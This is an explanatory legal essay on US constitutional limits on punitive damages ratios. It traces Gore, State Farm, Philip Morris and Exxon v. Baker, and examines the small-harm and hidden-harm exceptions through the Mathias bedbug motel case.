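# Small, Nominal and Hard-to-Detect Harms as Exceptions to Single-Digit Punitive Damages Ratios

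## Punitive damages and the constitutional ratio

Punitive damages are money that a defendant who loses a civil lawsuit pays on top of the plaintiff's compensation, to punish especially bad conduct and deter its repetition. American courts have awarded them since the early days of the republic, sometimes in amounts far larger than the plaintiff's loss. Since 1996 the U.S. Supreme Court has struck down some of these awards as unconstitutionally large. Much of the argument is about the ratio of punitive to compensatory damages. The Court has said that ratios far above nine to one will rarely be constitutional, but that higher ones may be allowed where the harm is small, hard to detect or hard to value in money.

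### Three kinds of damages

Compensatory damages cover the plaintiff's losses. Some losses are economic, such as hospital bills, missed wages or the lower resale value of a car. Others are noneconomic, such as pain, grief or humiliation, and cannot be documented with receipts. The noneconomic part can be much larger. In *Philip Morris USA v. Williams* (2007), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a smoker's death, the jury had put the economic loss at about $21,000 and the noneconomic loss at about $800,000.

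Nominal damages are a token sum, often one dollar, that a court awards when the defendant violated the plaintiff's rights but the plaintiff proved no loss. Someone who walks across a neighbor's field without permission has trespassed even if the field is undamaged, and a court can recognize the trespass by awarding one dollar.

Punitive damages depend more on how badly the defendant behaved than on what the plaintiff lost. Courts presume that compensatory damages have already made the plaintiff whole, so a punitive award must be justified by the defendant's culpability. State law decides how much culpability is enough. Alabama's statute, for example, requires "oppression, fraud, wantonness, or malice". The plaintiff usually keeps the money, although some states, including Oregon, take a share.

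A jury normally sets all these amounts, and judges then check them. A trial judge who finds a punitive award too high can order a remittitur, a reduction to the most the law allows, and an appeals court reviews the constitutional question without deferring to the trial judge. In the smoking case, for example, the jury awarded $79.5 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut that to $32 million, and the Oregon Court of Appeals restored the full award.

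### Why the Constitution limits them

The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take a person's property without due process of law. The clause covers jury verdicts in private lawsuits because the jury applies state law and the state's courts enforce the result.

The Supreme Court objects to very large punitive awards on two main grounds. The first is that people are entitled to fair notice of which conduct will be punished and how severe the punishment might be. The second is that such awards can be arbitrary. Punitive damages serve the same purposes as criminal penalties, retribution and deterrence, but a civil defendant lacks the special protections of a criminal trial. Juries often work from vague instructions, and evidence of a company's wealth may tempt them to punish it for being big. The Court concluded that a "grossly excessive" award serves no legitimate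 state purpose and so takes property arbitrarily.

Justices Scalia, Thomas and Ginsburg never accepted this rule. Scalia and Thomas believed the Constitution places no limit on the size of punitive awards, and Ginsburg thought the matter belonged to the states. A majority still supported the rule each time, by five votes to four in 1996 and six to three in 2003.

### *Gore* and the three guideposts

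The U.S. Supreme Court first threw out a punitive damages award for its size in *BMW of North America, Inc. v. Gore* (1996). Ira Gore, an Alabama doctor, had paid a little over $40,000 for a new BMW. Nine months later, a car detailer noticed that it had been repainted. BMW's American distributor had a policy of selling damaged cars as new, without disclosing the repair, if the repair cost no more than 3 percent of the suggested retail price. Repainting Gore's car had cost $601.37, about 1.5 percent.

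A former dealer testified that repainting reduced a car's value by about 10 percent, so the jury awarded Gore $4,000 in compensatory damages. It added $4 million in punitive damages, matching Gore's argument for a penalty of roughly $4,000 on each of a thousand cars. His evidence showed that BMW had sold 983 repainted cars across the country without disclosure. The Alabama Supreme Court objected that the jury had counted sales in other states, many of them lawful there, and cut the award to $2 million, which still left a ratio of 500:1.

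The justices found the reduced award grossly excessive and sent the case back. They reached that result through three tests, now known as the *Gore* guideposts:

1. How reprehensible was the defendant's conduct?
2. How does the punitive award compare with the actual or potential harm to the plaintiff?
3. How does the award compare with the civil penalties for similar misconduct?

The Court calls reprehensibility the most important of these. In a later case it set out the factors that bear on it:

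- whether the harm was physical or only economic;
- whether the defendant showed indifference to, or reckless disregard of, other people's health or safety;
- whether the victim was financially vulnerable;
- whether the defendant acted repeatedly or just once;
- whether the harm came from malice, trickery or deceit, or from an accident.

One factor in the plaintiff's favor may not be enough to sustain an award, and if none is present, any punitive award is suspect. None of the factors weighed heavily against BMW. Gore's loss was purely economic, and the repainting did not affect the car's safety or performance. The record showed no deliberate lies by BMW, and its 3 percent threshold matched the strictest state disclosure statute then in force.

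The Court called the 500:1 ratio "breathtaking". The award was still 35 times the combined loss of all fourteen Alabama buyers of repainted BMWs, at $4,000 each. The comparison with official penalties did not help Gore either, since Alabama could fine a company at most $2,000 per violation under its deceptive-practices statute. Other states allowed fines of up to $5,000 or $10,000. A distributor could not have known from those figures that it was risking millions.

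The ratio test includes "potential harm," which matters when a scheme fails. Three years before *Gore*, the Court upheld a $10 million award that was 526 times the plaintiffs' actual damages, because the scheme would have cost them far more had it succeeded. Measured against that potential loss, the ratio was no more than about 10:1.

### *State Farm* and the single-digit presumption

In *Gore*, the U.S. Supreme Court rejected a ratio of 500:1 without suggesting where ratios become constitutionally doubtful. It gave a number in *State Farm Mutual Automobile Insurance Co. v. Campbell* (2003). In 1981 Curtis Campbell pulled out to pass six vans on a two-lane road in Utah. An oncoming driver swerved to avoid him and died in a crash that also left a third driver permanently disabled. Campbell's insurer, State Farm, could have settled both claims for his policy limit of $50,000. Instead it assured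 Campbell and his wife that their assets were safe and went to trial, against the advice of one of its own investigators. The jury found Campbell entirely at fault, and the judgment came to $185,849. State Farm at first refused to pay the amount above the policy limit, and its lawyer suggested that the couple put their house up for sale.

State Farm eventually paid the whole judgment, but the Campbells sued it for bad faith, fraud and intentional infliction of emotional distress. Much of their evidence concerned a nationwide company program to hold down claim payments. The jury awarded $2.6 million in compensatory damages and $145 million in punitive damages. The trial judge reduced these to $1 million and $25 million, but the Utah Supreme Court restored the full $145 million, a ratio of 145:1.

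The Supreme Court reversed. It held that Utah's courts had punished State Farm for its business practices around the country, most of which had nothing to do with its treatment of the Campbells, and that the company's wealth could not justify the award. The Court again declined to set a fixed limit on the ratio, but said that in practice "few awards exceeding a single-digit ratio" of punitive to compensatory damages, "to a significant degree, will satisfy due process."

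That sentence is the source of the single-digit presumption. The Court supported it with its own precedents, one of which had described an award of more than four times compensatory damages as close to the constitutional line, and with some 700 years of statutes providing for double, triple or quadruple damages. It called these ratios "not binding" but "instructive". The Court used the word "presumption" a little later and more narrowly, against an award with a 145:1 ratio.

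The single-digit ratio is a presumption, not a fixed cap of the kind a legislature might enact. The Court said that "few awards" exceeding it "to a significant degree" will satisfy due process, which allows for some exceptions and suggests that ratios slightly into double figures are not the real target. It also said expressly that there is no rigid benchmark and that the right amount depends on the facts of the defendant's conduct and the plaintiff's harm. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that numerical limits would be unobjectionable in a statute, but that the Court was turning its flexible guides into something close to "marching orders". Her worry was reasonable as a prediction of how lower courts might treat the number, but it overstates what the majority wrote.

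A single-digit ratio can also be unconstitutional. The Court said that where compensation is substantial, a punitive award merely equal to it may already reach the constitutional limit. Nine times the Campbells' compensation would have been $9 million, yet the justices thought the facts would likely justify a punitive award at or near $1 million, or about 1:1. They reasoned that $1 million was complete compensation for eighteen months of distress, that nobody had suffered physical injury in the dealings with the insurer, and that damages for outrage and humiliation already contain some punishment, which a large punitive award would duplicate.

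So the tolerable ratio tends to fall as compensation rises. That makes some sense if the aim is a total large enough to punish and deter, because a large compensatory award already punishes and deters to some extent.

### Harm to people outside the lawsuit

In both *Gore* and *State Farm*, the plaintiffs wanted the jury to look past their own loss to a pattern of conduct affecting many others. *State Farm* barred punishment for dissimilar conduct, but that leaves the question of whether a jury may punish a defendant for harming other people through the same conduct and in the same way.

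In the Philip Morris case, the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a jury may punish a defendant for injuries to people outside the lawsuit. Jesse Williams had smoked Marlboros heavily, in significant part because he thought it was safe, and the jury found that the company had knowingly deceived him about this. His widow's lawyer asked the jurors to think about how many other Jesse Williamses there had been in Oregon over the previous forty years. Philip Morris asked the judge to instruct the jury that it could not punish the company for injuries to other smokers, who might bring their own lawsuits, but the judge refused.

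The Court held, five to four, that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for nonparty harm, meaning injury to people who are not plaintiffs in the case. A defendant has no chance to contest such injuries. Philip Morris could not show, for example, that a smoker who never came to court had known cigarettes were dangerous. The jury would also be guessing at how many victims there were, how badly they were hurt and in what circumstances. The Court found no precedent for punishing on this basis, and it read its earlier references to "potential harm" as meaning harm the plaintiff might have suffered.

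Plaintiffs may still introduce harm to others as evidence of reprehensibility, because conduct that endangers many people is likely to be worse than conduct that endangers few. The four dissenters doubted that anyone could apply the distinction. Justice Stevens wrote that the "nuance eludes me," arguing that a jury that raises its award because the defendant's conduct injured bystanders is punishing the defendant for those injuries.

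He has a point about how jurors think, but the distinction has some content, as the *Gore* verdict shows. Multiplying $4,000 by a thousand cars punishes the defendant for each sale to a stranger. A jury does something different when it decides that a deceit was worse because it put the whole public at risk, and then chooses a sum that fits the wrong done to this plaintiff, even if both methods can produce a large number. The Court left it to the states to keep juries from confusing the two. Where the evidence or the lawyers' arguments create a significant risk of that confusion, a court must offer some protection if the defendant asks for it. The justices sent the case back without deciding whether $79.5 million, roughly 100 times the compensation, was too much.

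### Since 2007

The Court does not appear to have ruled again on the constitutional size of a punitive award. In 2025, Sierra Health and Life asked it, in a *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, No. 24-1077, to review a Nevada award of $160 million in punitive damages on top of $40 million in compensation, and to decide whether the *Gore* guideposts apply when a state statute authorizes the punishment. The parties asked the Court to drop the case on May 6, 2025, in Sierra Health and Life's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss* (2025), and the Court did not answer the question. The justices have since agreed to hear *Jouppi v. Alaska*, according to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme Court To Decide Standard For Analyzing Excessive Fines Clause Challenge* (2026). But that case concerns the forfeiture of an airplane under the Eighth Amendment, which the Court held in 1989 does not limit punitive damages between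 private parties.

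## What the Supreme Court said about small and hidden harms

The case for ratios above nine to one starts with two sentences in *Gore*. They are on page 582 of the official report, where the U.S. Supreme Court was explaining why it would not decide such cases by a mathematical formula. A low compensatory award, it said, "may properly support a higher ratio" than a high one. Its example was "a particularly egregious act" that caused "only a small amount of economic damages". It added that a higher ratio "may also be justified" in two other kinds of case. Together, the sentences cover three situations:

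- a particularly egregious act caused little economic damage, which is the small-harm exception;
- the injury is hard to detect;
- noneconomic harm is hard to value in money.

In *Gore*, the Court cited no authority for any of these exceptions. In an 1885 case it had quoted two pages earlier, an Iowa court took the opposite view, writing that when actual damages are small, exemplary damages (an older name for punitive damages) "should not be so large". The justices did not explain why a small loss should justify a higher ratio until 2008, in a case about an oil spill.

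### From caution to exception

In *Gore*, the Court treated these situations as reasons to distrust formulas. They were not yet exceptions, because the Court had not suggested any limit near nine to one. They became exceptions seven years later in *State Farm*, where the Court qualified its statement about single-digit ratios almost at once. It repeated the *Gore* language about egregious acts and small economic damages, and said that in such cases ratios "greater than those we have previously upheld" may be constitutional. The highest ratio it had upheld by then was about 10:1, counting potential harm.

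The Court was less committed to the other two situations, hidden injury and harm that is hard to value in money. It put them in a parenthesis after a "see also" citation, and described *Gore* as "positing" that they might call for a higher ratio. Later in the opinion, it gave no weight to the Utah court's argument that State Farm would face punishment in only one of every 50,000 cases.

### Dicta, "may", and the missing ceiling

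All of these passages are dicta, statements that the Court did not need for its result and that do not strictly bind later courts. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down Gore's award because BMW's conduct was not bad enough to justify $2 million, so it did not need to decide what ratio a worse act might support. The plaintiffs in *State Farm*, where the Court also struck down the award, had a large compensatory verdict, so small harm was not at issue. The Court has never upheld a punitive award on the ground that the harm was small, hidden or hard to price. It upheld an award three years before *Gore* because the scheme had threatened a much larger loss than it caused.

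Defendants should be careful with this point, though, because the sentence about single-digit ratios also went further than the Court needed to decide *State Farm*. The 145:1 award, on $1 million in compensatory damages, would have failed under a limit of 20:1 or 50:1 as well, and the Court called the case "neither close nor difficult". The same six justices put both statements in the same short discussion, so it would be selective to treat the number as settled law and the exception as a stray remark.

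The word "may" is a more serious limitation because it allows a court to accept a higher ratio without requiring it to. A plaintiff who fits the exception must still persuade the court that the particular sum is reasonable.

The Court also did not say how high the ratio can go. The 500:1 ratio in *Gore* involved mild misconduct and the 145:1 ratio in *State Farm* involved substantial compensation, so neither sets the ceiling for an outrageous act that did little damage. Punishment must still be reasonable and proportionate to the plaintiff's harm. That requirement must allow large multiples of very small sums if the exception is to mean anything, but the Court gave no method for deciding when a multiple is too large.

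### Does a hidden injury also require egregious conduct?

In *Gore*, the phrase "particularly egregious act" applies only to the example of small economic damages. The next sentence, on hidden injuries and hard-to-price harm, has no such condition, and the word "also" suggests separate grounds for a higher ratio. That makes some sense, because a wrongdoer who expects to be caught one time in ten comes out ahead if he pays only for the harm he did that one time, whether or not his conduct was outrageous.

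The outcome in *Gore* is evidence against a purely literal reading. Ira Gore did not notice his small loss for nine months, so his injury was hidden, but the U.S. Supreme Court did not discuss this. It found none of the aggravating factors that mark especially bad conduct, and it rejected the award, which had a ratio of 500:1. The result could mean that a hidden injury justifies a higher ratio only when the conduct is also egregious, or that it justifies some increase but nothing close to 500:1.

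The second explanation seems to fit the words better. It also requires less than it may appear to, because state law already makes serious culpability a condition of punitive damages. A plaintiff with a hidden injury would need to meet that threshold without also showing that the defendant's act was among the worst of its kind. But reprehensibility remains the most important guidepost, so a court that finds the conduct only just bad enough to punish is unlikely to allow much of an increase.

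### "Economic" loss or total compensation

Suppose a company commits the same outrageous fraud against two customers, and each loses $500. One also receives $1,500 for distress, and the other receives $1 million for distress. Both can claim the small-harm exception if it requires only that economic loss be small, but only the first can if total compensation must be small.

*Gore* and *State Farm* both use the narrow word "economic," and the Court plainly distinguished economic from noneconomic harm, since the very next sentence of *Gore* refers to "noneconomic harm." A plaintiff with low bills and a large distress award can therefore argue that the Court's wording covers her. She could add that the worst insults to a person's dignity often cause the victim no financial loss.

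The rest of the two opinions is against her. In *Gore*, the general statement concerns "low awards of compensatory damages", and the economic loss appears only as an example. In *State Farm*, the U.S. Supreme Court followed the exception with what it called the converse, that when *compensatory* damages are substantial, a lower ratio may be the most that due process allows. That is the converse only if the exception concerns small compensation. The ratio's denominator is also total compensation, and it would be odd to judge smallness by a different figure.

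*State Farm v. Campbell* is the best evidence that small economic harm alone does not justify a higher ratio. The Court said the Campbells had "suffered only minor economic injuries" during the eighteen months in which State Farm refused to pay. If economic harm were the test, they would have been promising candidates for a higher ratio. But the Court called their $1 million award for emotional distress substantial and suggested a ratio of about 1:1.

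The Campbells may instead have failed to qualify for the exception because there was no particularly egregious act. The Court said that State Farm's handling of the claims "merits no praise", but it thought a modest punishment would have been enough. The justices never said which condition was missing, but their reasons for a ratio near 1:1 were mostly about the size and nature of the compensation, and would apply just as well to a couple whose insurer had behaved worse.

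So the safer reading is that total compensation must be small. A large distress award would then take a plaintiff out of the exception, however little money she lost. Evidence that raises the compensatory award may also lower the ratio a court will tolerate, which affects how lawyers present a case.

### *Exxon v. Baker*

The U.S. Supreme Court explained the exception most fully in *Exxon Shipping Co. v. Baker* (2008), which it decided under maritime law rather than the Due Process Clause. Federal judges develop maritime law themselves unless Congress legislates. The case arose after the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran onto a reef off Alaska in 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil. A jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages against Exxon, and an appeals court cut the award to $2.5 billion. The Supreme Court limited it to $507.5 million, the same as the compensatory damages.

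To find the right limit, the U.S. Supreme Court looked at what juries and judges usually award. In one large study of state civil trials, the median jury ratio was 0.62:1, but a minority of very high ratios pulled the mean up to 2.90:1. The Court used the median as a rough guide to what people consider reasonable in cases without exceptional blame. It set some cases apart, including those with "modest economic harm or odds of detection", where it acknowledged that courts had allowed higher awards. "Modest" describes both the harm and the odds, so the Court meant small losses or low odds of catching the wrongdoer, neither of which the *Exxon Valdez* spill involved.

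*Punitive Damages by Numbers*, an article in the *Supreme Court Economic Review*, criticized this use of the median as an upper limit and noted that the 1:1 rule might have implications beyond maritime cases. If the rule did spread, the kinds of cases the Court set apart would matter more, because plaintiffs would need to have such a case to get any ratio above 1:1, not just one above 9:1.

The Court had described the same idea earlier in the opinion, on page 494, in different words again. It said that heavier awards "have been thought to be justifiable" when wrongdoing is hard to detect, which raises the "chances of getting away with it". The same was true, it said, when the injury and the compensatory award are both small, "providing low incentives to sue". The versions compare as follows:

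| Passage | Small harm | Difficulty of detection | Harm that is hard to price |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gore* (1996) | Egregious act, little economic damage | Hidden injury | Included |
| *State Farm* (2003) | Same as *Gore* | Hidden injury, in a parenthesis | Included, in the same parenthesis |
| *Exxon*, page 494 (2008) | Small injury and small compensatory award | Hidden wrongdoing | Absent |
| *Exxon*, later passage (2008) | Modest economic harm | Low odds of detection | Absent |

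### Why the change of wording matters

The change from hidden injury to hidden wrongdoing could decide a case. A patient who wakes from surgery with a damaged nerve knows that she is hurt, but if the surgeon falsified the chart she may never learn that he was at fault. Conversely, a factory may openly release a chemical whose effects on health take twenty years to appear. Gore's case does not help to separate the two, because he did not know that his repainted car was worth less or that BMW had concealed the repair.

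The Court's reasoning in *Exxon* covers both the surgeon and the factory, since either may escape a lawsuit. But the Court cited the "injury is hard to detect" sentence from *Gore* as its authority and gave no sign that it meant to change the rule. A patient who relies only on the surgeon's concealment has the better argument from the rule's purpose but the weaker one from the wording of the constitutional cases, because the words that fit her case come from *Exxon*, a maritime decision.

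The page 494 passage also opens with the phrase "Regardless of culpability", which probably means that, among defendants who already deserve punishment, a low chance of detection or a small recovery is a further reason for a heavier award. The phrase cannot mean, as it literally suggests, that egregious conduct is irrelevant to the small-harm exception. For small harms, the Court cited the *Gore* sentence about a "particularly egregious act" and a comment in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American common law, about torts "committed for an outrageous purpose". It had also just said that American courts generally reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct. Latourette (2009), an article on the decision's consequences for environmental cases, likewise described the exceptions to both the constitutional and the maritime limits as depending largely on the defendant's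 culpability.

The Court's point about incentives to sue supports the total-compensation reading. A person who can recover $1 million for distress has a strong incentive to sue, even if her economic loss was only $500. The Court did go back to "economic harm" in the later passage, but the plaintiffs in *Exxon* were seeking economic losses, so the choice of word made no difference in that case.

Under the *Restatement* comment, nominal damages are enough to support punitive damages when someone commits a tort for an outrageous purpose but causes no significant harm. The U.S. Supreme Court quoted this with apparent approval and did not limit it to trespass or any other particular tort. The comment covers whether a jury may add punitive damages to a token sum, but not how much the jury may add.

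*Exxon*'s account of the exception is weaker authority than *Gore* and *State Farm*. The Court was describing an exception it did not apply, under law separate from the Due Process Clause, in a part of the opinion that only five of the eight participating justices joined. It also restated the single-digit presumption in stronger terms than before, saying that *State Farm* had approved a single-digit maximum "in all but the most exceptional of cases". A plaintiff who cites *Exxon* for the exception should expect the defendant to cite that line in reply.

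Neither *Exxon* passage mentions noneconomic harm that is hard to value. The history the Court recounted there may partly explain the omission. Some early punitive awards may have made up for intangible injuries that ordinary damages did not cover, but courts now compensate pain and distress directly and treat punitive damages as punishment and deterrence. If a jury set compensation too low, raising the punitive award to make up the difference looks like a way to compensate the plaintiff rather than punish the defendant. A plaintiff can still argue that a ratio means little when its denominator is a guess, and that is a fair reason not to apply the presumption mechanically. However, she would be relying on one clause in *Gore* and a parenthetical in *State Farm*.

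## Small harm from outrageous conduct: the Mathias bedbug case

The Supreme Court has described the small-harm exception three times without ever relying on it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, applied the same idea six months after *State Farm*. In *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging, Inc.* (2003), Judge Richard Posner upheld punitive damages of 37 times the compensation for two motel guests bitten by bedbugs. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Due process does not require that punitive damages be capped* describes this as the Seventh Circuit's first application of *State Farm*. The case has become a standard reference, and Bublick's *Mathias V Accor Economy Lodging* (2023) discusses Posner's method in a book of landmark punitive damages cases.

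### What the motel did

The motel, a Motel 6 in downtown Chicago, charged upwards of $100 a night. In 1998 its extermination service, EcoLab, found bedbugs in several rooms and offered to spray every room for $500. The motel refused. When bedbugs turned up again the next year, it had EcoLab spray a single room and tried unsuccessfully to get a free sweep of the whole building.

By the spring of 2000 the desk clerks were giving refunds to guests who complained of bites. The manager found bedbugs in some of the rooms and recommended closing the motel to spray all of it, but the company refused. One guest left his room after insects bit him, found insects in the next room, and found more within 18 minutes of moving to a third. In July the management admitted to EcoLab that it had a "major problem with bed bugs" and was only "chasing them from room to room". It told the clerks to call the insects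 ticks, apparently to alarm guests less, although ticks are more dangerous because they spread Lyme disease.

Burl and Desiree Mathias, a brother and sister, checked in that November. They had come to Chicago for a packaging trade show (Greenburg 2003, *Chicago Tribune*). The motel put them in Room 504, which it had marked "DO NOT RENT UNTIL TREATED" but had not treated. It filled 190 of its 191 rooms that night, including others with the same marking. The jury awarded each sibling $5,000 in compensatory damages and $186,000 in punitive damages, a ratio of 37.2:1.

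The motel argued that it had been careless at worst, which would have ruled out punitive damages under Illinois law. Posner found ample evidence of recklessness, meaning an unjustifiable failure to avoid a known risk. He thought that renting the rooms without a warning amounted to fraud and probably to battery as well, because a person can commit battery by acting while knowing that a harmful contact is substantially certain to follow. A district manager had known of the risk and failed to deal with it, which was enough to make the company liable for punitive damages.

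The facts seem to satisfy four of the five *State Farm* reprehensibility factors, all but financial vulnerability, though Posner did not go through them. The guests suffered physical injury, and the motel disregarded their health, did so repeatedly, and lied about the insects.

### Why compensation was not enough

The motel argued that the Constitution allowed at most $20,000 in punitive damages for each plaintiff, four times the compensatory damages. Posner answered that the Supreme Court had not laid down a 4:1 rule or a single-digit rule, and that "it would be unreasonable to do so". He read *State Farm* narrowly, as creating only a presumption against a ratio of 145:1, although he had just quoted its sentence about single-digit ratios.

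Judge Posner could have made the point more easily by quoting the small-harm exception, which follows in the same passage of *State Farm*. He instead reasoned from the purposes of punishment, but still relied on all three situations mentioned in *Gore*.

He began with three precepts of criminal punishment:

- The penalty should be proportional to the wrong, though it may be heavier where offenders are rarely caught, as with littering, or where the crime pays well, as with drug trafficking.
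- People should have reasonable notice of the penalty, so that they can decide rationally how to act.
- The penalty should depend on what the defendant did and not on who the defendant is, "even if the who is a huge corporation".

The precepts call for standards instead of improvisation, but Posner acknowledged that they do not set a maximum ratio. To find one, he had to ask why courts award punitive damages. English judges first confirmed their power to do so in the eighteenth century, when criminal enforcement was primitive. Posner thought punitive damages still eased the burden on the criminal courts by letting victims of minor crimes sue instead of relying on prosecution.

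His example was deliberately spitting in someone's face. This is a crime, but a lawsuit can deter it cheaply if the damages amount to a civil fine. He gave three reasons why compensation alone would not work:

- The injury is mostly to the victim's dignity, so a court cannot easily put a figure on it.
- The sum would be too small to make suing worthwhile, and the victim might hit back instead.
- Anyone willing to pay the small sum could go on spitting at people with impunity, which might also provoke violence.

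Posner wrote that these considerations matter less when the injury is a billion-dollar oil spill or another huge economic loss. In *State Farm*, the Campbells' $1 million in compensatory damages had greatly reduced the need for a huge punitive award. He considered the bedbug case closer to the spitting case. The motel's behavior was outrageous, but the harm was slight and hard to quantify because much of it was emotional.

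The comparison with the Campbells also favors the total-compensation reading of the exception. The Mathiases qualify on either reading because each received $5,000 in total compensation. But Posner treated the Campbells' compensation as a reason to punish less, even though it was for distress.

### Profit from concealment

Spitting in someone's face earns the offender nothing, whereas the motel may have made money by hiding its infestation. It kept renting rooms at prices guests would not have paid had they known the risk, and Posner suspected that the refunds cost less than closing the building would have. Calling the insects ticks may also have delayed lawsuits. Posner added that a wrongdoer who is "caught" only half the time should pay twice as much when he is caught, which is the simplest form of a detection multiplier.

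Some arithmetic on the opinion's figures supports him. At $100 a room, 190 rooms bring in $19,000 a night. The motel's proposed limit would have cost it $50,000 in total, or less than three nights' rent, while the verdict cost it $382,000, or about twenty nights' rent. This comparison uses rent rather than profit and leaves out other guests who might have sued. Still, a company that expected at most one such lawsuit, costing it less than three nights' rent, would have had little reason to close for fumigation.

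The decision drew praise at once. Catherine Sharkey, then a law professor at Columbia, told Greenburg that it was "very significant", partly because courts had not paid enough attention to what punitive damages are for. *Don't let the bed bugs bite* (2003), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, called the four-times figure arbitrary and praised Posner for rescuing the Supreme Court with a theory.

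### The cost of suing

The $50,000 figure is Posner's. Each of the two plaintiffs would have received $5,000 in compensation and $20,000 in punitive damages. A lawyer working for the usual contingent fee of 33 to 40 percent would have earned at most $20,000 for a trial and an appeal, compared with about $126,000 to $153,000 on the actual verdict. Posner thought that with the lower stakes the plaintiffs might well have had difficulty financing the lawsuit.

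Posner considered the company's net worth of $1.6 billion only for its effect on litigation. Wealth alone cannot justify punitive damages, but a rich defendant can afford an extremely aggressive defense, which raises the other side's costs and discourages lawyers from taking the case. Posner found it hard to explain otherwise why the motel fought so stubbornly over such modest sums, and inferred that it was "investing in developing a reputation intended to deter plaintiffs". He also remarked that net worth is a poor measure of resources, since a company that raises money from shareholders has a larger net worth than an identical company that borrows.

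Critics can object that Posner tested only the motel's 4:1 limit, which he found too low, whereas the presumption in *State Farm* begins above 9:1. At 9:1 the two plaintiffs would have received $100,000 between them, of which their lawyer would have taken $33,000 to $40,000. Perhaps that would have been enough, but a careful lawyer would discount it for the chance of losing, and at even odds the expected fee falls back to $20,000 or less. The cost of suing therefore explains why 4:1 was too low and is a decent reason to think 9:1 was too low as well, but it does not explain why the right ratio was 37:1.

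A more basic objection is that the difficulty of hiring a lawyer is a matter of policy and has no place in a constitutional test. In *State Farm* the U.S. Supreme Court said that the insurer's wealth and its low odds of punishment "had little to do with the actual harm sustained by the Campbells". The cost of a lawyer likewise has little to do with the harm caused by bedbug bites. If a state wants people to bring more small lawsuits, its legislature can make losing defendants pay the plaintiffs' legal fees.

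Sharkey's *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* (2013) gives this objection some support. Sharkey explains that, in the standard economic account, punitive damages make a wrongdoer bear the full cost of the harm when compensation alone would not lead him to take worthwhile precautions. In her view, the Supreme Court has "all but rejected economic deterrence" and increasingly emphasized retribution.

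She also points out that punitive damages belong to state law, which leaves legislatures and state courts some freedom to pursue deterrence anyway. This seems to be the best answer to the objection. Due process forbids awards that go beyond a state's legitimate purposes, so the state's purposes are part of the constitutional question. If one of Illinois's purposes is to bring small but outrageous wrongs to court, an award large enough to do that is less likely to be arbitrary. A court may then weigh the cost of suing as a policy reason within the constitutional test, but that cost cannot justify an award out of proportion to the wrong. The weakness of *Mathias* is that Posner supplied this purpose himself, citing no Illinois decision that adopted it.

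Posner's position looks stronger since the U.S. Supreme Court's maritime decision in *Exxon*, which remarked on low incentives to sue. But the Court also quoted Posner's concession in *Mathias* that, without guidelines like those for criminal sentences, the amount of any punitive award would inevitably be arbitrary. It used that concession to argue for a fixed numerical limit.

The argument is weaker when thousands of customers with tiny losses can sue together, because their lawyer does not need a high ratio to make the case pay. Chief Judge Frank Easterbrook (2011) made this point in *Esurance Insurance Company v. Lukus Keeling*, which involved a proposed class of motorists who said that their insurer had sold them worthless coverage. The company had issued more than 50,000 policies and collected about $614,000 in premiums, roughly $12 a policy. Easterbrook wrote that losses this small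 could justify a substantial multiplier, "at least if this were individual rather than class litigation", and cited *Mathias* for the trade-off. Posner had not mentioned class actions, but the limit follows from his reasoning.

### One thousand dollars a room

Each plaintiff's $5,000 and $186,000 add up to $191,000, or $1,000 for each of the motel's 191 rooms. Posner thought this was probably not a coincidence. The plaintiffs' lawyer had not suggested a number, so the jurors seem to have chosen the figure themselves.

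Judge Posner treated the jury's apparent use of the hotel's room count to set the award as harmless, because "the judicial function is to police a range, not a point". It looks less harmless after *Philip Morris*, four years later, in which the U.S. Supreme Court barred punishing a defendant directly for harm to nonparties. Multiplying by the number of rooms resembles the per-car penalty in *Gore*. The Court had already given a warning in *State Farm*, where it faulted Utah's courts for deciding "other parties' hypothetical claims" and quoted, as an example, their remark that the harm was "minor to the individual but massive in the aggregate".

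One of its worries was that a defendant might pay several times for the same conduct, since other victims could also sue. This had already begun to happen in *Mathias*, where the brother and sister each received the full $1,000 a room, so the motel paid for the whole building twice. If one guest from each of the 190 occupied rooms had sued and won the same punitive award, punitive damages for that one night would have totaled about $35 million.

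The award's defenders can reasonably reply that 191 is a poor count of victims, since one of those rooms was empty, others may have had no bedbugs, and guests had been complaining for months before the Mathiases arrived. The jurors may have wanted a way to turn their outrage into a dollar figure, or they may have been measuring how large a risk the motel took when it refused to spray the building. *Philip Morris* still permits juries to consider that risk when judging reprehensibility.

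But a penalty of $1,000 a room has another problem, which Posner did not discuss. If a motel with 20 rooms had behaved in exactly the same way, the jury's formula would have given each plaintiff $20,000 in total, of which $15,000 would be punitive, a ratio of only 3:1. The punitive award would be less than a tenth of the one in *Mathias* because the business was smaller. This fits badly with Posner's own principle that punishment should not depend on who the defendant is.

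If the case came to trial today, the evidence about the other rooms would still be admitted because it proved what the motel knew. Posner called the motel's attempt to exclude that evidence frivolous, and *Philip Morris* does not make it inadmissible. The motel could now demand some protection, however, such as an instruction that jurors must not punish it for harming guests who were not plaintiffs. If the judge refused, the motel would have a good argument on appeal, and the likely remedy would be further proceedings rather than a lower constitutional ceiling.

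A new jury could then hear the instruction and return the same $186,000, and nobody would know whether it had again based the award on the number of rooms. In a case like this, it is fair to ask, as Colby (2008) did in the *Yale Law Journal*, whether the use of nonparty evidence to show reprehensibility was "the exception that swallowed the rule".

### Did the ratio depend on the other guests?

A flaw in the jury's arithmetic would matter little to later plaintiffs if Posner's reasons for allowing a high ratio concerned the two plaintiffs in *Mathias*, but *Philip Morris* would have removed the basis for those reasons if they concerned everyone who had stayed at the motel.

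The Seventh Circuit itself has supported the second view. In *Munro v. Golden Rule Insurance Company* (2004), a health insurer had disputed $3,885.01 in hospital charges and then paid them during the lawsuit. The case could stay in federal court only if more than $75,000 was at stake, which required a large punitive award. The insurer cited *Mathias* to show that such an award was possible. The court replied that *Mathias* allows a large multiple "when a defendant's acts inflict small losses on hundreds of people". It found no widespread injury in the Munros' case and sent it back to state court.

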